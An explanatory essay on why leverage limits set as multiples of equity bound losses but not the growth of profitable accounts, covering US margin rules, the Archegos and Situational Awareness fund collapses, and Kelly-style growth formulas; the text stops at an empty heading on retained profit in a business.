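# Why leverage limits tied to an account's equity bound losses but not wealth built from profit

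## Equity, margin and buying power

A leverage limit caps how large a position a trader may hold relative to the trader's own money. Brokers, banks and regulators mostly set these limits as multiples of that money, so a trader who makes a profit may borrow more. If every credit limit is a multiple of the trader's own money, does anything stop a profitable account from growing? The question applies to hedge funds, private traders, and AI agents that run a trading account or a business on someone's behalf.

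The equity in a brokerage account is the market value of its shares plus any cash, minus the broker's loan. Leverage is the total position divided by equity. At 1x the customer has paid for the whole position, and at 2x borrowed money has paid for half of it.

Horner (2025), in *What to Know About Margin*, a guide for customers of the broker Charles Schwab, gives the example of a trader who buys a $50 stock with $5,000 of cash and a $5,000 loan. If the price rises to $70, the trader repays the loan with $400 of interest and keeps a profit of $3,600, compared with $2,000 for someone who bought with the cash alone. If the price drops to $30, the trader loses $4,400, compared with $2,000 for the cash buyer.

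The broker holds the shares as collateral and wants them to be worth comfortably more than the loan. The margin requirement sets the size of that cushion as the share of a position that the customer's own equity must cover. Initial margin applies when the customer buys, and maintenance margin, which is usually lower, applies while the customer holds the position. When equity falls below the maintenance level, the broker issues a margin call, a demand to add money or cut the position. If the customer does not meet it, the broker may sell the customer's holdings.

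Buying power is the largest position the account may hold, and it follows from the margin requirement in one step. Write E for equity, P for the position and m for the margin requirement as a fraction. The rule is that equity must cover the required share of the position:

E ≥ m × P, and therefore P ≤ E / m.

The largest position an account can hold is its equity divided by the margin requirement, m, so its maximum leverage is 1/m. A 50% requirement allows 2x leverage and a 25% requirement allows 4x. A customer who may not borrow has a 100% requirement and 1x leverage. Each additional dollar of equity adds 1/m dollars of buying power, whether the account holds ten thousand dollars or ten billion.

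An account with $10,000 of equity and a 50% requirement has $20,000 of buying power. The customer borrows $10,000 and buys $20,000 of shares, which rise by a quarter to $25,000. The loan is still $10,000 (leaving interest aside), so equity is now $15,000, and the same rule allows a position of $30,000. The profit has reduced leverage from 2x to about 1.67x, and the customer can bring it back to 2x by borrowing another $5,000 to buy more shares.

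This requires no new deposit. Horner explains that once a broker has approved an account for margin, the customer can borrow against its equity at any time without further paperwork or loan approval, within the terms of the margin agreement.

A leverage limit tied to an account's equity is a proportional cap, which is set as a multiple of the account's equity or earnings and rises with them. A fixed cap is set in dollars, shares or contracts and stays the same as the account grows.

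### The US rules

The Federal Reserve's *Credit by Brokers and Dealers (Regulation T)*, the basic American rule on borrowing to buy shares, sets initial margin at 50% of market value for most shares. Its definition of equity treats deposits and unrealized gains alike. A share is valued at its cost on the day of purchase and at the previous day's closing price after that, so Monday's gain adds to buying power on Tuesday, before any sale.

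When a profit raises an account's equity above the required margin, Regulation T calls the difference "margin excess". In the example, a $25,000 position requires $12,500 of margin and the account has $15,000 of equity, so the margin excess is $2,500. The customer may withdraw it, or the broker can record it in a special memorandum account, a running credit that the customer can later use as margin. At 50% margin, a $2,500 credit supports another $5,000 of shares. Payments and transfers out reduce the credit, but the regulation does not provide for reducing it when prices fall. Under Regulation T, the borrowing power created by a profit can therefore remain after the profit is lost.

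The percentage has changed a good deal since the rule began. In 1934 the Federal Reserve let brokers lend between 55% and 75% of a security's market value, depending on the security, so an investor with $10,000 of equity could hold between about $22,000 and $40,000 of shares. The Federal Reserve's *Supplement to Regulation T* (1968) set the maximum loan at 30%, which reduced the amount the same investor could hold to about $14,300. Both limits, like the present one, were percentages of market value.

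Regulation T governs the purchase. If prices fall afterwards, the broker may leave the original loan in place. The continuing requirement is set by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, whose rules are subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's Rule 4210 requires customers to maintain equity of at least 25% of the market value of their shares. The account that borrowed $10,000 to buy $20,000 of shares reaches this minimum when the shares have lost a third of their value. They are then worth $13,333, and subtracting the $10,000 loan leaves $3,333 of equity, a quarter of their value.

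Brokers may require more than these minimums, and FINRA obliges them to have procedures for setting their own requirements. According to Horner, Schwab can raise its requirements at any time without advance notice. A higher requirement lowers the multiple, sometimes at a bad time for the customer, but the limit is still a multiple of equity.

Customers with larger accounts can often use portfolio margin, which bases the requirement on the combined risk of their holdings. Regulation T does not apply to portfolio margin accounts. The broker groups all positions that depend on the same stock or index, then calculates what each group would gain or lose at ten evenly spaced price changes. It nets gains against losses at each price change and takes the largest net loss as the margin requirement, subject to a small minimum per contract. FINRA sets the range of price changes at 15% up or down for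 a single stock, 10% up or down for an index of smaller companies, and 6% up or 8% down for a broad index of large ones.

A customer who owns only $1 million of one stock would lose $150,000 at the bottom of the range, so the margin requirement is $150,000. If the customer also owns put options, which gain value when the stock falls, the largest loss is smaller and so is the requirement. The same equity can therefore support a hedged portfolio several times larger than an unhedged one.

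The table applies the formula E / m, using the lowest margin the rules permit, to an account with $1 million of equity before and after a $500,000 profit.

| Requirement | Margin | Highest leverage | Largest position on $1 million | Largest position on $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation T, 1968 | 70% | 1.4x | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| Regulation T, 2026 | 50% | 2x | $2 million | $3 million |
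| Rule 4210 maintenance | 25% | 4x | $4 million | $6 million |
| Portfolio margin, one stock | 15% | 6.7x | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| Portfolio margin, large-company index | 8% | 12.5x | $12.5 million | $18.75 million |

Going down the rows, the leverage varies almost ninefold. Going across, a 50% gain in equity always gives a 50% larger position.

### The 2026 change to day trading

Until June 2026, a minimum dollar balance restricted small, active accounts. FINRA required a "pattern day trader" to keep at least $25,000 in the account at all times. The label applied to anyone who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security on the same day) within five business days, unless those trades were 6% or less of the customer's total.

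The rule dated from 2001, when regulators worried that customers were losing money by trading, largely because commissions were high, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), which sets out FINRA's reasoning. A Senate subcommittee had reported in 2000 that the average day trader needed gains of more than $200,000 a year just to cover commissions and fees. By 2026 most brokers had stopped charging commissions, and many could monitor accounts in real time. Customers also told FINRA that to avoid the classification they were holding positions overnight they would rather have sold, which added to their risk.

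Pattern day traders above the $25,000 floor had their own proportional cap. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) gives the cap for shares as four times the amount by which equity at the previous day's close exceeded the maintenance margin on existing positions. A trader who ended the day with $30,000 in cash could trade up to $120,000 of shares the next day.

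FINRA (2026) abolished the category, the $25,000 minimum and the day-trading formula in Regulatory Notice 26-10, which took effect on 4 June 2026. It now requires customers to keep enough equity for the size of their market exposure throughout the trading day. The broker works out how much cash the customer could withdraw while still meeting the maintenance requirement. If a trade pushes that amount below zero, the account has an "intraday margin deficit".

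Suppose an account holds $10,000 in cash and the customer buys $40,000 of shares in the morning. The 25% requirement takes up all $10,000 of equity, so the customer can't withdraw anything. If the customer buys another $10,000 of shares, the requirement rises to $12,500 and the account has a deficit of $2,500. The broker may block the second purchase, or calculate the deficit at the end of the day and ask for the money. Customers who habitually leave deficits unpaid can lose the right to borrow more for up to 90 days.

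The 50% initial margin still applies to what the customer keeps overnight. Under Regulation T, the broker combines all of a day's transactions before checking for a shortfall, so the 50% requirement doesn't apply to shares bought and sold within the day. At a broker that requires only the minimum margin, this account can hold $40,000 during the day and $20,000 overnight.

Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to switch to the new rules. FINRA's *Understanding the New Intraday Margin Requirements* (2026) warns investors that their firm may keep the old rules, including the $25,000 minimum, during the transition. Where the new rules apply, a small account can start day trading with borrowed money much sooner. For an account already well above $25,000, the fourfold multiple is about the same as before.

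### Where the dollar figures are

Now that the $25,000 minimum is gone, the main dollar amount in the ordinary margin rules is the $2,000 of equity a customer needs before borrowing. The others are minor, such as per-share minimums on short sales of low-priced stocks and allowances for small deficits.

Portfolio margin has higher minimums. FINRA's *Interpretations of Rule 4210* (2024) set the minimum account at $100,000 where the broker could monitor and block trades in real time, and at up to $500,000 where it could not; FINRA revised that interpretation in 2026. An account below $5 million must hold margin against the risks it takes during the day on much the same terms as for positions it holds at the close. Above $5 million, FINRA drops that requirement, though the broker must still monitor the risk. A customer also needs $5 million of equity to hold unlisted derivatives, meaning privately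 negotiated contracts whose value depends on a share or an index, in a portfolio margin account. If equity falls below that figure, FINRA gives the customer three business days to restore it, either by a deposit or "through favorable market action", so profit counts the same as new money.

The terms are easier still for the wealthiest investors. An investor worth at least $45 million, with at least $40 million of that in financial assets, can count as an "exempt account" after meeting certain disclosure conditions. The broker then does not have to collect any margin on some types of debt, including many mortgage-related securities, but any losses it leaves uncollected reduce its own regulatory capital.

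All these thresholds are minimums: an account that grows past one can borrow more per dollar of equity, and none of them caps the account's size. FINRA also requires each broker to set its own fixed dollar cap on the total credit it will extend to any one customer, and FINRA's *Margin Interpretation Updates* (2026) left that duty in place.

### Loans to businesses

Lending outside brokerages mostly takes the same form. When a bank lends money to buy shares and takes shares as security, the Federal Reserve's Regulation U limits the loan to 50% of the current market value of the shares held as security, according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement*.

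Ordinary business loans rely on covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its finances. A common covenant limits a firm's total debt to a multiple of its annual earnings, usually before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If the multiple is four, a firm that earns $10 million may owe up to $40 million. If it earns $15 million the next year, it may owe up to $60 million under the same contract.

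Other covenants limit debt to a multiple of equity, which is equivalent to a margin requirement. If debt may not exceed k times equity, total assets may not exceed (1 + k) times equity, which is the formula E / m with m = 1 / (1 + k). A firm that may borrow one dollar for each dollar of equity has the same limit as a stock account with a 50% margin requirement.

A margin customer, however, can use new buying power simply by placing an order, while a covenant only caps a firm's debt and obliges nobody to lend up to the cap. The firm whose ceiling has risen from $40 million to $60 million generally has to find someone willing to lend the other $20 million, and that lender can examine the business and refuse. Retained profit, which a firm keeps instead of paying out to its owners, adds directly to equity, and the firm can spend it on growth without borrowing.

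## What a leverage cap limits, and whose losses

A leverage cap protects the lender first and the trader only in part. The lender loses money when the position is worth less than the loan and the trader cannot make up the difference. The trader can lose most of their equity well before that. Ruin means that equity falls to zero, or so low that the trader cannot continue. Its likelihood depends on which assets the trader holds as well as how much they borrowed.

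### From the margin call to the lender's loss

The customer in the earlier example puts up $10,000, borrows $10,000 and buys $20,000 of shares. The customer's loss, as a share of equity, is leverage times the percentage fall in price, so at 2x a 10% fall costs 20% of the equity. When the shares have fallen by a third, to $13,333, the account is at the 25% maintenance minimum and the customer has lost two thirds of the $10,000. The broker has lost nothing, and won't unless the shares fall below $10,000, half of what they cost.

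Write L for leverage at purchase and m for the maintenance requirement. The account reaches the margin call after a price fall of

(1 − mL) / (L × (1 − m)),

and the lender starts to lose after a fall of 1/L. With a 25% requirement, the results are:

| Leverage at purchase | Price fall at the margin call | Equity lost by then | Price fall at which the lender starts to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 73% | 92% | 80% |
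| 1.5x | 56% | 83% | 67% |
| 2x | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 3x | 11% | 33% | 33% |
| 4x | 0% | 0% | 25% |

A customer who borrows only a little can lose 92% of the equity without getting a margin call. The broker makes that call when the loan looks unsafe, and a small loan stays safe even after large losses.

In every row, equity at the time of the margin call is 25% of the position's value, so a further 25% fall in price uses it up. The maintenance requirement is therefore also how far the price can fall between the call and the end of the sale before the lender loses money.

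A price gap can use up that cushion at once. After bad news overnight, a share may open far below the previous day's close, and the broker has no chance to sell at a price in between. If the $20,000 of shares open 60% lower, they are worth $8,000 against a loan of $10,000. The owner has lost all $10,000 of their own money and still owes $2,000 after the shares are sold, which the broker loses if the owner can't pay.

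A slow sale can do the same damage. A broker can sell $13,333 of a large company's shares in seconds, but a fund with $13 billion in a handful of companies may need days or weeks, and its own selling pushes the price down. The lender gets the loan back only if the average sale price is no more than 25% below the price at the time of the call. As the finance blog Streetwise Professor explains, a large holder can't keep its distress secret, and others hurry to sell the same shares first, which lowers the price further.

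Forced selling also makes part of the owner's loss permanent. Suppose the shares fall 40% from the purchase price, to $12,000. Equity is then $2,000 and the requirement is $3,000. A customer with no cash to add must sell $4,000 of shares to cover the $1,000 shortfall, because each dollar of sales lowers the requirement by only 25 cents. That leaves $8,000 of shares and a $6,000 loan. If the price then returns to the purchase price, the remaining shares are worth $13,333 and the equity is $7,333, whereas someone who had bought without borrowing would have recovered the whole loss.

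Profit can protect an account from all this only if the customer doesn't borrow against it. If the $20,000 of shares first rise by a quarter to $25,000, and the loan stays at $10,000, the margin call still comes at $13,333, now 47% below the peak. If the customer instead borrows another $5,000 to buy more shares and get back to 2x, the position is $30,000, the loan is $15,000, and the call comes at $20,000, a third below the peak. The share price is then 17% below what the customer first paid. A trader who borrows up to 2x after every gain will face a margin call if the shares then fall by a third, however large the past profits.

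The cap determines how large a fall would wipe out the account, but the likelihood of that fall depends on which investments the trader chooses. A broad share index rarely halves within a few months, but a single technology company's shares can, so two accounts at 2x leverage may comply with the same rule and have very different chances of ruin.

### The 2010 cap on currency traders

Regulators sometimes cap leverage to protect the borrower. In October 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives, limited leverage for retail currency traders to 50x on the major currency pairs and 20x on the others. Even at 50x, a trader loses all their equity if the price moves 2% against them.

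Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, measured the effect of the US cap by comparing the change among US traders after it with the change among European traders over the same period. European traders could serve as a comparison group because their regulators at the time left leverage to the brokers, who almost always offered more than 50x. A turbulent month in the currency markets would affect both groups, so the comparison would remove its effect.

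The trading records came from a social network that collected them directly from accounts at close to 50 brokerages. They cover nearly equal numbers of US and European traders. Heimer and Simsek took data on the brokers' capital from CFTC filings. They also obtained second-by-second quotes from about 80 banks in the wholesale market to check whether brokers began charging retail customers more.

US traders' monthly volume fell by 23% relative to the Europeans'. Before the cap, the fifth of traders who used the most leverage had net returns 30 to 40 percentage points a month lower than the fifth who used the least. The average high-leverage US trader lost 44% a month. The cap improved high-leverage traders' returns by 18 percentage points a month, about 40% of that loss. It made no significant difference to traders who used little leverage.

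Part of this came at the brokers' expense. Their capital above the regulatory minimum fell by about 25% relative to CFTC-regulated firms that did not offer retail currency accounts. Only four of the roughly 25 brokers operating when the rule took effect were left by the time of the study, and Heimer and Simsek suspect that lost revenue caused much of the consolidation. The gap between buying and selling prices did not widen significantly, so customers did not pay for the rule through worse prices.

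The traders benefited mainly because they made fewer and smaller trades, and so paid less in trading costs. Their returns before those costs hardly changed, which means they were not choosing better trades. The CFTC had announced nine months before the cap that it intended to restrict leverage, and neither trading volume nor returns moved significantly then. This makes it more likely that the cap itself caused the later change, rather than a divergence between the two groups that had already begun.

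This is good evidence that a proportional cap can reduce losses among people who lose money on average, but a trader who had been losing 44% a month would still lose about 26%. The study sorts traders by how much leverage they used, and its headline results are averages, so we can learn little from them about the minority with a real edge. The cap may well have slowed growth for those traders, but it did not stop growth at any fixed level. A trader who turned $1,000 into $100,000 could hold $5 million of euros under the 50x limit, up from $50,000.

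### Archegos, 2020–21

Archegos Capital Management, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's personal fortune, made very large profits for about a year and then collapsed within days. Most of its positions were total return swaps. The bank usually buys the shares itself. It pays the client any gain on them, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a financing charge, so the client bears the gains and losses of a holding much larger than the margin it posts. Regulation T's 50% requirement did not apply to these contracts, and each bank negotiated its own terms.

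Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that lost the most, agreed in 2019 to a 7.5% margin on Archegos's swaps, according to a 2021 investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for the bank's board. That margin allows leverage of about 13x.

When the shares rose, the banks paid Archegos the gain in cash. Archegos could post the cash as margin on new swaps without selling anything. Because its positions were so large, the banks' purchases to hedge the new swaps pushed the same shares up further, which produced more gains and cash. Prosecutors treated this as market manipulation, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

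The SEC alleged in 2022 that Archegos grew from about $1.5 billion of equity and $10 billion of exposure (the total size of its positions) in March 2020 to more than $36 billion of equity and $160 billion of exposure at its peak a year later. Exposure rose sixteenfold, while leverage fell from about 6.7x to about 4.4x. A 7x cap on the whole firm would have permitted both the starting point and the peak.

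Between 11 and 19 March 2021, shortly before Archegos collapsed, Credit Suisse sent it $2.4 billion, most of it profit on the swaps, according to Paul, Weiss. The bank was trying at the time to get Archegos to accept higher margins.

The following week the media company ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest positions, lost about half its market value. On the evening of 25 March, Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of exposure and $9 to $10 billion of equity left. Its leverage had roughly tripled, to almost 13x, because the losses cut its equity by around three quarters but its positions by only a quarter.

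When Archegos could not meet its margin calls, several banks that had financed similar positions had to sell the same shares at the same time. None of them had a full view of the others' lending. Those that sold early lost little, but Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and the lenders' combined losses were around $10 billion. The margin each bank held might have been enough for a small client whose shares it could sell in an afternoon.

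### Situational Awareness, 2024–26

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to invest in companies that stood to gain from AI, mainly suppliers of chips, computing and power. Its backers put in roughly $225 million that year. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) traces the fund's growth through the quarterly reports of US-listed holdings that large investment managers file with the SEC. The reported positions rose from $0.25 billion at the end of 2024 to $5.52 billion at the end of 2025 and $13.68 billion by March 2026. These are notional values, which count an option at the value of the shares it covers, so they exceed the money the fund had at stake.

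The fund borrowed heavily to buy listed shares. Duprey (2026), in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude*, puts its leverage at up to four times equity. A syndicated report published by NDTV, *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, says some banks offered loans of four to five times the fund's capital. Those loans would have allowed leverage of five to six times equity, though the fund may not have borrowed the full amount.

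NDTV reports that the fund sought more credit from additional banks, including Barclays, as some of its positions reached record highs. Barclays refused because so much of the portfolio was in one industry. That refusal limited the fund's borrowing before the losses, but it was based on the bank's judgment about concentration, not on a limit set as a multiple of equity.

AI-related shares fell sharply in July 2026. The fund's four largest holdings at the end of March each lost more than 35% in July, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). For comparison, the portfolio margin rules test a single stock against a 15% fall. The fund had also bet against software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose, so bets that might have offset the losses added to them instead.

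BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) notes that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, stayed near its record high. Over four trading days, however, a Morgan Stanley index of recently rising shares fell 17.4%, its worst four-day decline on record.

The fund's prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their securities, demanded more margin, but the fund's private holdings were hard to turn into cash. It held a large stake in the AI company Anthropic, which had to approve any transfer of its shares, so the fund could approach only existing shareholders. According to *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026), the fund offered them part of the stake on 29 July at a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours to decide. On a $5 billion stake, that discount would cost $1 billion.

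According to that article's headline, the fund sold the stake, but other accounts report that the fund kept it. Li (李), in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, a Chinese article relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the fund kept about $5 billion of Anthropic shares and sold about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. Citadel agreed to the deal within 24 hours and paid less than the market price. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, add that Citadel bought only the part of the share portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money.

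Because the buyer had cash, the banks avoided the kind of drawn-out sale that had cost Archegos's lenders so much. The press accounts describe no losses at the banks. The fund's investors took the loss, which Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* puts at 65% after fees for the third quarter.

The size of that loss also casts doubt on the highest leverage figures. At 4x, a 25% fall in prices wipes out a fund's equity. This fund's main holdings fell by more than 25%, yet it kept about a third of its equity. The 4x figure probably describes only its listed shares, or a brief peak in its leverage.

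### Where the $20 billion came from

News reports on the fund often mention that it started with $225 million, gained more than 1,000%, and had well over $20 billion of assets after about two years. A gain of 1,000% multiplies money by eleven, which would turn $225 million into about $2.5 billion, only an eighth of $20 billion. Reaching $20 billion from the starting money alone would take a gain of nearly 8,800%. The rest of the assets must have come from money that investors added later, profit on that money, or borrowing.

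The timing of the returns allows a rough split. Li reports a 439% return for the first half of 2026. Suppose the $20 billion was all equity at the end of June, and investors added nothing in those six months. The fund then began the year with $3.7 billion and earned the other $16.3 billion. Suppose also that the 1,000% gain is measured to the end of June. The original $225 million had then only doubled by the start of 2026, to about $460 million, and the other $3.2 billion belonged to later investors.

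On these assumptions, about four fifths of the $20 billion is profit earned in 2026, mostly on later investors' money. The share would be lower if new money arrived between January and June or if the total includes borrowing.

The amount of borrowing is harder to establish. The page *Hedge fund profile* summarises a regulatory filing from April 2026 that lists 81 owners for the fund and $9.3 billion of gross assets, a figure that includes whatever the fund bought with loans. The published totals for July conflict. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports a peak of $45 billion that month and about $10 billion after the sale, while Faber had called it a $24 billion fund a day earlier.

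NDTV puts the fund's July loss at about 67%. If the remaining $10 billion was all equity and nobody had withdrawn money, the fund began the month with about $30 billion of equity and $15 billion of borrowed money, or fund-wide leverage of 1.5x. If the entire $45 billion was equity, a 67% loss would be $30 billion, the loss Dina reports, but would leave $15 billion, not $10 billion. The Free Press puts the loss at roughly $35 billion, which matches the drop in assets from $45 billion to $10 billion, so its figure may count loan repayments as losses.

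An investor with $100 in the fund in January had $539 at the end of June, and a 65% loss then reduced that to about $189, which matches the 88.5% gain for the year to September that Hedgeweek reports from Aschenbrenner's letter to investors. Someone who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 left. A fund can be well ahead for the year while its investors as a group have lost money, if enough of the money arrived late. For example, $100 invested in January and $500 in July would have left about $364 out of $600.

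Both Archegos and Situational Awareness could borrow more as their profits grew, and margin calls forced them to cut back only after prices had fallen. Archegos did not survive. At Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner promised to run the listed portfolio without leverage while the firm worked out what lessons to draw, and the fund resumed trading listed shares in September. By the end of that month it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI computing company whose shares fell 58% in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. It is unclear whether the fund still owned the shares when they fell.

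Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that in November Aschenbrenner was considering a return to leveraged trading. Despite margin calls along the way, a dollar left in the fund from January to September had become $1.89 of equity. At the same leverage multiple, that equity would support 89% more borrowing than at the start of the year.

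## How profit compounds under a leverage cap

An account that borrows up to a proportional cap can keep growing at the same percentage rate however large it gets. The cap changes that rate, and therefore how soon the account reaches a given size, but it doesn't limit how large the account can become. A standard formula from investment theory makes this precise and shows how a cap can help a trader who would otherwise borrow too much.

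### The growth rate

Suppose a trader puts an account into a single strategy and holds leverage at a constant multiple, L. Let r be the interest rate, which the trader earns on spare cash and pays on loans. Let m be the edge, the strategy's expected return above r after costs, and let s be its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly returns. The long-run compound rate at which equity grows is

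g(L) = r + L·m − L²s²/2.

The first two terms are the average return on equity. For each dollar of equity, the trader holds L dollars of the investment, which earn r + m each on average, and owes L − 1 dollars, which cost r each. The difference is r + L·m. An account with no position earns r, and each dollar invested per dollar of equity adds m.

The last term is the drag from volatility. Gains and losses multiply, so a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel out. If the price rises 10% one year and falls 10% the next, an account without borrowing ends with 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of its starting equity. Ignoring interest, an account at 2x leverage gains 20%, then loses 20%, and ends with 96%. At 4x it ends with 84%. Each doubling of leverage quadruples the loss. The losses average roughly 0.5%, 2% and 8% a year, the values of L²s²/2 when volatility is 10%.

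Garivaltis (2019), in *Long Run Feedback in the Broker Call Money Market*, traces a similar loss through the trades. An investor with $100 borrows another $100 and buys a share index. The index rises 10%, leaving the investor with $220 of shares and $120 of equity, and the investor borrows $20 to buy more shares and return to 2x leverage. When the index falls back to its starting level, the $240 of shares shrinks to $218.18, which leaves $98.18 after the $120 loan. Someone who bought the index without borrowing still has $100. Holding leverage constant means buying after every rise and selling after every fall, and the cost of doing so grows with volatility.

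The formula comes from the logarithm of equity. If equity changes by a small fraction x over a short period, its logarithm changes by ln(1 + x), which is close to x − x²/2. At an annual rate, the average of x is r + L·m. Leverage multiplies the volatility s by L, so the average of x² is close to L²s², and half of that is the drag. These growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 7% raises equity by about 7.25% over a year.

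Since the drag rises with the square of leverage and the average return only in proportion to it, growth climbs at first, peaks and then falls. A little more leverage adds to the average return at the rate m and to the drag at the rate L·s². The two are equal at

L* = m / s².

This is the growth-optimal leverage, also called the Kelly leverage. John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the principle in 1956 for a gambler who bets a fixed share of his money on each horse race in a series. *Leverage efficiency* (2011) credits this form of the result to the economist Robert Merton's work in 1969.

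At the Kelly leverage L*, the growth rate peaks at r + m²/(2s²). The curve is symmetric around this peak, so at twice L* growth falls back to r, which the account could earn with no position. Garivaltis (2019), in *Two Resolutions of the Margin Loan Pricing Puzzle*, calls borrowing past the peak "insane" because it lowers growth and adds risk.

### Why the size of the account drops out

The growth rate g(L) does not depend on equity, so two accounts with the same leverage, edge, volatility and interest rate grow at the same rate, even if one holds $10,000 and the other $10 billion. A proportional cap restricts only L, so it can change the growth rate, but the new rate is still the same for accounts of every size.

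To see that this leaves wealth without a maximum, write E₀ for the starting equity. After t years,

ln(equity) = ln(E₀) + g·t + a random term.

The random term typically grows with the square root of time, while g·t grows in proportion to time. If g is positive, g·t eventually outweighs the random term, and equity passes any given level. The average time for equity to grow from E₀ to a target K is ln(K/E₀)/g. A tighter cap may lower g and lengthen this time, but it remains finite as long as g is positive.

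Tian and Zhu (2020), in *A Portfolio Choice Problem Under Risk Capacity Constraint*, prove a version of this for an investor who may hold no more than a set fraction of wealth in stocks. If the investor would otherwise hold more, the best policy is to hold exactly the maximum at all times. Wealth then follows the same kind of random growth as without a cap, but with a different rate and volatility. If the cap is a dollar amount instead, the fraction of wealth at risk shrinks towards zero as the investor gets richer.

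Pirvu and Žitković (2007), in *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints*, find the same distinction for limits on potential losses, which banks and funds commonly use. A limit set as a percentage of wealth allows the same portfolios at every level of wealth. A limit set in dollars has no effect on a small account, but above some level of wealth it restricts which portfolios the account can hold, and it becomes more restrictive as wealth grows.

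Lenders have a reason to let a good client grow. Garivaltis (2019), in *Nash Bargaining Over Margin Loans to Kelly Gamblers*, models a broker and a client who bargain over the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the client's equity. The terms they settle on depend on the investment's return and volatility and on the broker's cost of funds, but not on the client's wealth. The broker's profit is a fixed percentage of the client's equity, so in the long run the two grow at the same rate.

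### The assumptions

The formula assumes that the edge stays constant and that the trader's own orders don't move prices. Both assumptions fail once an account is large enough relative to its market. Returns then shrink, which can stop the account from growing even though a leverage cap would not.

It also assumes that profit stays in the account. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (Peters, 2009) recounts Kelly's counterexample of a gambler whose wife gives him one dollar a week to bet on horses. He can't reinvest what he wins, so his winnings add up instead of multiplying, and he does best by taking the bet with the highest expected return. A trader whose employer withdraws all the profit at the end of each year is in much the same position.

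Brokers charge more than the risk-free rate, so assuming that traders borrow at r understates their costs. According to Garivaltis's bargaining paper, Interactive Brokers, a low-cost firm, charged 3.9% on the first $100,000 of a loan and 2.7% on the part above $3 million in March 2019. A growing account therefore gets somewhat better terms. If the S&P 500 has a 9% growth rate and 15% volatility, the Kelly leverage is 2.8x at the higher rate and about 3.3x at the lower one. At a high enough rate, borrowing isn't worth it. For an investment with an average return of 9% and volatility of 20%, that rate is 5%. The trader then stays at 1x, and the account still grows.

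Loans might also run short. In the market that Garivaltis's paper on long-run feedback describes, the lenders' pool of money grows only by the interest it earns. Borrowers who use Kelly leverage tend to grow faster than the pool, so interest rates rise and their leverage drifts down towards 1x. Their growth rate falls to that of someone who buys the index without borrowing, so their wealth still grows with the index. A borrower who begins at 2x ends up, on average, with no more than twice the wealth of that unleveraged investor.

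According to the same paper, Kelly borrowers would eventually own the entire stock market if lenders supplied unlimited money at a low fixed rate. Any formula that assumes a constant edge must fail before that point.

### Two accounts

Two hypothetical accounts each start with $10,000 and face an interest rate of 3%. One has a modest edge of 6% and volatility of 20%, while the other has a strong edge of 20% and volatility of 10%. The table gives each account's growth rate and the years it needs to reach $1 billion, a hundred-thousandfold increase.

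| Leverage | Modest edge: growth rate | Modest edge: years to $1 billion | Strong edge: growth rate | Strong edge: years to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 7% | 164 | 22.5% | 51 |
| 1.5x | 7.5% | 154 | 31.9% | 36 |
| 2x | 7% | 164 | 41% | 28 |
| 3x | 3% | 384 | 58.5% | 20 |
| 4x | −5% | typical account shrinks | 75% | 15 |

With the modest edge, the Kelly leverage is 0.06/0.04, or 1.5x. A 2x cap doesn't constrain a well-informed trader, who would choose 1.5x anyway, but it protects an overconfident trader who would have chosen 4x. At 4x, the typical account falls from $10,000 to about $6,100 in ten years, even though the edge is real, while at 2x it roughly doubles.

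A looser cap may not protect anyone. Portfolio margin permits leverage of up to 12.5x on a broad index of large companies. If such an index had the modest account's edge and volatility, a trader who stayed at that limit would lose about 90% of the account's equity in a typical year.

The strong edge has a Kelly leverage of 20x, so every cap in the table slows the trader's growth. At 20x the formula gives a growth rate of 203%, but a 5% fall in price would wipe out the account before the trader could adjust. A 2x cap reduces the rate to 41%, and the account then takes about 28 years to reach $1 billion. A 4x cap shortens that to about 15 years. If borrowing is banned, it takes 51 years, and the account continues to grow at 22.5% after that.

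Each tenfold increase in equity takes the same time, whatever the starting balance. At 2x leverage, the strong account takes 5.6 years to grow from $10,000 to $100,000, and 5.6 years to grow from $100 million to $1 billion. By then its borrowing has grown from $10,000 to $1 billion under the same rule.

These dates are for a typical account, and results would vary widely with luck. After 28 years at 2x, about two thirds of accounts with the strong edge would hold between $350 million and $2.9 billion. That edge would also be exceptional, at twice the strategy's volatility. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025) uses typical figures for the S&P 500 that put the edge at 0.4 times volatility. The modest account, at 0.3 times, is closer to what an ordinary investor can expect, and it would take more than 150 years to reach $1 billion.

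### Retained profit in a business

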